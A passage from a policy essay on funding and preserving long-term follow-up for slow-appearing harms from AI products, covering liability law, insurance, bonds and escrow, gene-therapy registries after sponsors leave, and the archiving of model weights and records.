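Suppose a release carries a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected cost is $20 million to society but only $2 million to a developer with $100 million in assets, because the developer can't lose more than it has. A $5 million safety measure that halves the risk would reduce society's expected cost by $10 million but the developer's by only $1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

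Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $1 billion, the premium would be at least $20 million, and an insurer that could verify the safety measure would lower it by about $10 million. The developer would then spend the $5 million. A bond, which is money or a guarantee that the developer forfeits if harm occurs, has the same effect on incentives. Escrow is similar, but a third party holds part of the product's revenue until a set date.

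A bond becomes very expensive when the harm it covers would take years to appear. If the developer pays 8 per cent a year for capital and the deposit earns 4 per cent, a $1 billion bond costs $40 million a year, or $600 million over 15 years. The expected harm in this example is $20 million. Insurance is cheaper because the same reserves can cover many unrelated risks.

Escrow costs less but may hold too little. Suppose a million teenagers each pay $60 a year for a companion chatbot, and the provider puts 5 per cent of that into escrow for five years. The fund would hold $15 million before interest. If 13 per cent of the users became isolated, it would have about $115 for each of them, enough for perhaps one session of counselling. The money would be more useful for funding the long-term study.

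### What liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers of defective software, including AI systems, liable for certain harms even if they were not careless. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but people whose injuries were slow to appear have 25 years. Few other rules would still help a person who is harmed at 14 and falls ill at 27.

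The directive has important gaps for the three deployments. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would include depression but probably not loneliness. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the developer of an open-weight model may not be liable, though a company that builds a commercial product with the model may be. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

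American law is less settled. California's SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its rules, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting privately certified developers from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

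Slow harms are also hard to prove in court. In the earlier example, a chatbot caused 30 of 130 cases of isolation, so there is a 23 per cent chance that it caused any given user's isolation. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 130 claims, and the provider would pay nothing. If each case of isolation does $100,000 of damage, a fund could instead pay each of the 130 users $23,000. The provider would pay about $3 million, which is the damage it caused, though the 30 people it harmed would get less than they lost and the other 100 would be paid for harm it didn't cause.

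In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way to hold developers liable for the risk of harms too large for them to pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the example above, the developer could not pay $900 million of the possible harm. If 50 small accidents happen for every disaster, adding $18 million to the damages for each accident would cover that amount. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would require a change in the law. It also works only for disasters that have smaller versions, and a harm that develops unnoticed for ten years may not be preceded by any.

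### What insurers have been willing to sell

Some insurers see AI as a business opportunity. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Its founders argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers would push developers to improve safety, much as they once promoted fire safety. The founders have a financial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible where insurers can assess the risk and pay for the losses.

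Some insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude it from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

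Insurers particularly worry that one fault could hit all their customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims and rarely more than 20. If they all come from one hidden backdoor, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims. The expected total loss is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs $1 billion available in the second, compared with about $20 million in the first.

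The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring each reactor operator to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what happens beyond that. Cristian Trout (2024) proposed a comparable arrangement for AI in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, with the government as insurer of last resort. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to carry insurance.

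### Can anyone put a price on a late harm?

Sceptics have a strong example in asbestos, which can cause cancer decades after a person inhales it. Insurers sold liability policies to asbestos companies for years without foreseeing the claims, which were a major reason Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Insurers could make the same mistake with companion chatbots, because nobody has better data on them than those insurers had on asbestos.

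An insurer doesn't need an exact figure, however. In the earlier example, the developer acts as if the risk costs $2 million when it really costs $20 million, an error of a factor of ten. A premium of $10 million or $40 million would be wrong by only a factor of two. Insurers could also revise the premium for new users as follow-up studies report results. But a frightened insurer might charge $200 million and stop a useful product, which is a reason for governments to share the most uncertain part of the risk.

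Asbestos also shows that the wording of an insurance policy matters. The old policies covered any harm that occurred during the insured year, whenever the victim claimed. Many liability insurers have since switched to policies that cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a chatbot harms a teenager in 2026 and she sues in 2036, the old kind of policy would pay, but the new kind would pay only if the provider had kept renewing it. A law that makes insurance for late harms compulsory would have to require the old kind, or require coverage to continue for a fixed number of years after the last sale.

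For open-weight models, attributing harm is a bigger problem than pricing it. If victims could trace only 5 per cent of the harm to a particular model, an insurer covering a 2 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm would expect to pay $1 million rather than $20 million. The small premium would give the developer little incentive to be careful. A levy on each large release, paid into a fund for victims of AI-enabled crime, would avoid the need to trace the model. But somebody would still have to set the levy, and developers outside the country could ignore it.

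### Do bonds favour large companies?

A fixed bond favors large developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily post $20 million, while a start-up or a university laboratory may have to abandon its release. Large developers could then support the rule because it removes competitors. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose developers give away much of the benefit and so can't recover the cost from users.

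But the present arrangement favours small companies that take large risks. A developer with $100 million in assets leaves other people to bear $18 million of its expected harm, whereas one with $2 billion would bear all $20 million itself. Making both cover the same risk removes an advantage the smaller one should not have.

Regulators can avoid most of the unfairness by basing the insurance requirement on how dangerous the product is, instead of requiring the same amount of cover from every developer. A small business that adapts a model to answer customers' questions would need little or no cover. A university that publishes a dangerous model would need a lot, but a government could pay the premium if the research is valuable enough. The university would still have to show an insurer how it had tested the model.

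A shared pool like the nuclear one would also lower the cost for small developers, though careful companies would pay for the accidents of careless ones. American nuclear operators addressed this problem by inspecting each other's plants. AI developers might do the same if they owed money for each other's accidents, but they would have to show their methods to competitors. A developer who had already published a dangerous model could also do little about what the inspectors found.

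## Keeping follow-up going after the developer leaves

A company that owes its patients fifteen years of follow-up may not last that long. If a small developer has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, it has a 54 per cent chance of closing within fifteen years. *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (Snow and Tobolowsky, 2025) lists such closures as one reason that long follow-up has proved hard. After a closure, the patients still carry the inserted gene, and someone else has to arrange and pay for their tests and notice if several of them develop the same cancer.

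### What the FDA recommends and what it can enforce

In its 2020 guidance, the FDA recommends only that sponsors consult the agency before closing down or before withdrawing or transferring a trial application. In its September 2025 draft on approved products, the FDA recommends a follow-up plan, "including funding", in case the sponsor stops running the study early. The draft cites the 2020 guidance on this point, although the earlier recommendation doesn't mention money. The funding recommendation dates from the FDA's final guidance on genome editing, published in January 2024. Pink Sheet's *Gene/Cell Therapies* reports that guidance on CAR-T therapies, published the same day, also included it.

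None of this is binding, and the FDA doesn't specify how much money a sponsor should set aside or who should hold it. If the money stays in the company's own account, creditors can claim it in a bankruptcy.

Licence conditions are stronger. In its approval letter for Skysona, the FDA (2022) required bluebird bio to follow at least 120 patients for 15 years each. The study must finish by April 2047, and the final report is due a year later. Doctors must therefore treat the last of the 120 patients by about April 2032, which may be difficult now that the FDA has restricted the product.

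The duty to continue follow-up falls on whoever holds the licence, so a buyer inherits it. The FDA can fine a company that neglects a required safety study, and it can withdraw an accelerated approval if the company doesn't pursue its confirmatory studies diligently. Both threats work on a company that wants to keep selling its product. But a bankrupt company can't pay a fine, and a company leaving the market loses nothing when the FDA withdraws its approval.

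Follow-up is cheap compared with the treatment. At an assumed $5,000 per patient per year, fifteen years would cost $75,000, or 2.5 per cent of a $3 million price. A regulator with the legal power could require the company to pay that sum, at each sale, into a trust that its creditors cannot claim.

### Three therapies whose makers sold or withdrew

bluebird bio was running short of money when two investment firms, Carlyle and SK Capital, completed their purchase of it in June 2025, as bluebird bio announced. It then became Genetix Biotherapeutics, a name close to the one it had used from 1992 to 2010, according to Genetix. Because the company itself survived, its licences and follow-up duties stayed where they were. The FDA restated the fifteen-year requirement for Skysona when it changed the label after the sale.

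Genetix now enrols patients in the follow-up study for Lyfgenia, its sickle cell therapy, and takes doctors' reports of cancer. Genetix (2026) reports treating more than 100 patients in 2025 and having its first profitable quarter, so it is more likely to be able to pay for the studies. But its published priorities for 2026 don't mention Skysona, whose patients need the closest monitoring. Genetix is also privately held, so outsiders may get less warning if money runs short again.

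Pfizer withdrew Beqvez, a haemophilia B therapy with a list price of $3.5 million, less than a year after the FDA approved it in April 2024. The company cited limited interest from patients and doctors, among other reasons. Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer discontinues hemophilia treatment Beqvez, emptying its gene therapy portfolio* reports that no patient seems to have received it outside a trial, and that Pfizer promised to keep supporting the trial participants.

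Pfizer is still responsible for following these patients. UC Davis' *A Phase 3, Non-Investigational Product, Multi Country Cohort Study* lists it as the sponsor of a long-term study with an expected enrolment of 173 men who received Beqvez or a haemophilia A therapy that Pfizer has also dropped. Investigators collect the data through the men's ordinary care, which should keep costs down. Pfizer has no other gene therapies on the market or in trials, so it has little commercial reason to do this work well, but it can easily afford it.

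Strimvelis, the gene therapy for ADA-SCID, has had three owners. GSK won European approval for it in 2016 and sold it to Orchard Therapeutics in 2018. Orchard later decided to stop investing in it, and the Italian charity Fondazione Telethon took over the licence in July 2023. By then 45 patients from more than 20 countries had received it. One was the boy whose leukaemia appeared 4.7 years after treatment. Ownership passed from GSK to Orchard between his treatment and his diagnosis.

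European regulators had made the Strimvelis registry a condition of the licence, and the licence holder must sponsor it until it closes, so that duty passed to the charity Fondazione Telethon when the European Commission transferred the licence. EMA's *Adenosine Deaminase Severe Combined Immunodeficiency (ADA-SCID) Registry for Patients Treated with Strimvelis* (2017) now lists the charity as the source of funding. The registry will stay open until its fiftieth patient has completed 15 years of follow-up, and the final report is due in June 2046. Fondazione Telethon reports that the EMA's expert committee recommended renewing the licence without a time limit in early 2026.

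The hospital probably mattered as much as the licence in keeping follow-up going. Doctors at San Raffaele in Milan give the treatment and run the registry's only investigator site, so families could deal with the same hospital through both changes of owner. According to *Gene therapy in rare diseases*, GSK chose a single site because opening one in every country, often for one child, would have cost too much. Parents and local doctors send in information online, and registry staff contact each family regularly.

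None of these cases shows what happens when a company goes bankrupt and nobody wants its product. European law partly covers this situation. The maker of a gene therapy must record which hospital received each dose and keep that record for at least 30 years after the dose's expiry date. If the maker goes into liquidation and nobody takes over the licence, the records go to the EMA. Hospitals keep records of which patient received each dose, so regulators could still find the people treated, but the rule provides no money to examine them.

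### Who should own the long-term data?

A registry shared by many hospitals and manufacturers doesn't depend on one company's survival. The Center for International Blood and Marrow Transplant Research (CIBMTR) collects outcomes after transplants and cell therapies, and helps gather results for the Medicaid sickle cell scheme. Several CAR-T manufacturers pay it to run the fifteen-year studies the FDA requires of them. If one manufacturer closed, CIBMTR would lose some income but would still have the data and its hospital contacts.

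A newer group, ReGenT, coordinates research on commercial gene therapies for diseases other than cancer. It has more than 55 treatment centres in several countries. Its leader, Sonali Chaudhury of Lurie Children's Hospital, argued at a conference in Boston that ownership of the broader data on patients' health should move from sponsors to academic centres (Kariyawasam-Chavez, November 2026).

Other speakers agreed that the present system has gaps, though nobody proposed relieving manufacturers of their legal duties. Akshay Sharma of St. Jude didn't want the whole burden to fall on sponsors. Nicole Verdun, a former FDA regulator, noted that therapies change owners while follow-up commitments stay with particular sponsors.

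Sponsors know the vector, they can arrange specialised tests for insertion sites, and a regulator can hold one named company responsible. But a sponsor's study is usually about its own product, and the company has a financial interest in finding no harm. Academic centres can compare products and collect information on organ damage or fertility that a sponsor might leave out. They also tend to outlive small biotechnology companies. However, the research grants that fund them often last only a few years.

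The panel didn't settle who would pay. Sharma warned that the cost of gene therapies was already "just unsustainable" for public health systems as more become available, so hospitals are unlikely to have much to spare. The manufacturer could sensibly pay the registry a lump sum for each patient at the time of treatment, while the manufacturer has the money, and the registry could own the data. The manufacturer would need access to the results, since it would still have to report to the FDA.

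### What would have to survive an AI model

AI companies withdraw products much sooner than drug companies do. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later. If the model caused a harm that took ten years to appear, the first cases would emerge in 2034, more than eight years after OpenAI removed it.

Some companies also shut down. Embodied, an American start-up, sold a $799 robot called Moxie as a companion for young children. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing after a funding round failed, and that the robots would soon stop working because they relied on its servers. Anyone who wants to check on those children in 2034 will have to find them without the company's help.

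Existing promises and laws protect only some of what researchers would need to investigate a late harm.

| What researchers would need | Existing promise or rule | Long enough for a ten-year latency? | If the company closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic keeps them for at least the life of the company | Yes, if Anthropic lasts | The promise ends |
| Version history and evaluation results | EU AI Act: ten years of technical documents for high-risk systems | Barely | National governments must arrange access |
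| Usage logs | EU AI Act: at least six months for high-risk systems | No | No special rule |
| A way to reach users | None | No | Contact is probably lost |

Anthropic's commitment, made in November 2025, covers every model the company has released publicly and any future models it uses heavily internally. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses about later models. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have welfare.

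Keeping weights costs very little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard disk. Researchers could use the stored weights to rerun old conversations. But Anthropic's promise to keep weights lasts only as long as the company exists, and an outside custodian would be most needed after that. The promise also doesn't give outside investigators a right to use the weights.

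Weights are also useless without software that can run them, and that software may not work on the computers available ten years later. A custodian should therefore keep the software and the standing instructions along with the weights. Once a year it could run 100 fixed prompts and check that the answers still match those recorded at release.

The AI Act's ten-year period for keeping documents starts when a system goes on the market. If a teenager starts using the system in its second year and falls ill ten years later, researchers will want the documents in year 12, when the provider may already have destroyed them. The requirement also covers only high-risk systems, which most companion chatbots aren't, although the EU's code of practice has a similar ten-year period for documents about the general-purpose models they're built on. California's SB 53 requires developers who remove passages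 from their published safety documents to keep the full versions, but only for five years.

Users' contact details are the least expensive item to keep, but also the easiest to lose. If a tenth of email addresses stop working each year, a provider can reach only about a third of its users after ten years. It could slow this loss by asking study participants for a second contact, such as a parent, and checking every year that both contacts still work.

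The developer's departure matters less for an open-weight model, because copies of the weights survive even if nobody maintains them. But investigators would still lose the unpublished test results, the description of the training data and any secret fingerprint.

If the maker of the colonoscopy aid closes, it could expose the harm by leaving doctors without the software. A hospital should therefore insist on software that can run for some months without the maker's servers, and use that time to test and rebuild its doctors' unaided skill.

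### Three designs for lasting custody

Keeping personal data for a long time also creates a risk that it will be sold if the company holding it fails. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it put its business up for sale, including the data of about 15 million customers. Around 1.9 million of them asked for their data to be deleted. A non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought most of the business for $305 million. A companion chatbot's records could be just as attractive to a buyer, and their sale could scare participants into leaving a long-term study.

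The fifteen-year chatbot study outlined earlier gives a rough idea of costs. Allowing for dropouts, its two groups of 3,900 teenagers would need about 84,000 person-years of follow-up. At an assumed $200 per person per year, it would cost about $17 million.

| | Developer duty with money set aside | Levy-funded registry | Deposit with a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What continues | A study of one product's users | A study of many products' users | Access to weights, versions and test results |
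| Cost | About $17 million per product | About $9 million per product if ten share a comparison group | Low, mainly secure storage |
| Privacy | The company may hold intimate data that it could exploit or sell | One body holds data about users of many products | Little personal data, but valuable trade secrets |
| If the developer fails | The money survives in a trust, but someone has to take over the work | The study continues | The records survive, but nobody follows the users |

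Making the developer responsible for follow-up is the simplest option to introduce, because gene therapy companies already have a similar duty. A bond or escrow could fund it. For follow-up to continue if the developer goes bankrupt, a trustee has to hold the money, and the developer has to name a successor, such as a university, that has agreed in advance to take over. Even then, a developer that runs its own study may design it badly or interpret doubtful results in its own favour.

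The levy is cheaper per product because all the products can share one comparison group. Ten groups of users plus the shared group would need 42,900 participants, compared with 78,000 for ten separate studies. If each of the ten providers earned $60 million a year, the programme would cost about 1 per cent of their combined revenue over fifteen years. A shared registry could also follow teenagers who move from one chatbot to another, which would be difficult in a single company's study.

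Providers would object that careful companies pay as much as careless ones, but the levy could be higher for products with more young users or longer daily use. A more serious weakness is that a registry depends on political support. In April 2025 the American government removed the staff who ran a national survey of new mothers begun in 1987. A levy paid into an independent trust would be harder to cut than an annual budget, but a legislature could still abolish it.

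A public deposit suits the models themselves. Developers would worry about theft, since one archive with the weights of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The archive could hold encrypted copies, with each developer and an independent trustee keeping parts of the key. The trustee would receive the developer's part if the company closed. The danger from a stolen model should also shrink over time, because a ten-year-old model will probably be far weaker than those anyone can download by then.

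For companion chatbots, the best arrangement is probably a levy-funded registry of users and a public deposit of the models. For an open-weight model, the deposit alone would be enough, because nobody has a list of users to follow. The developer should make the deposit before release and add each new version as it appears, because a company about to run out of money may already have dismissed the people who know where the old versions are.
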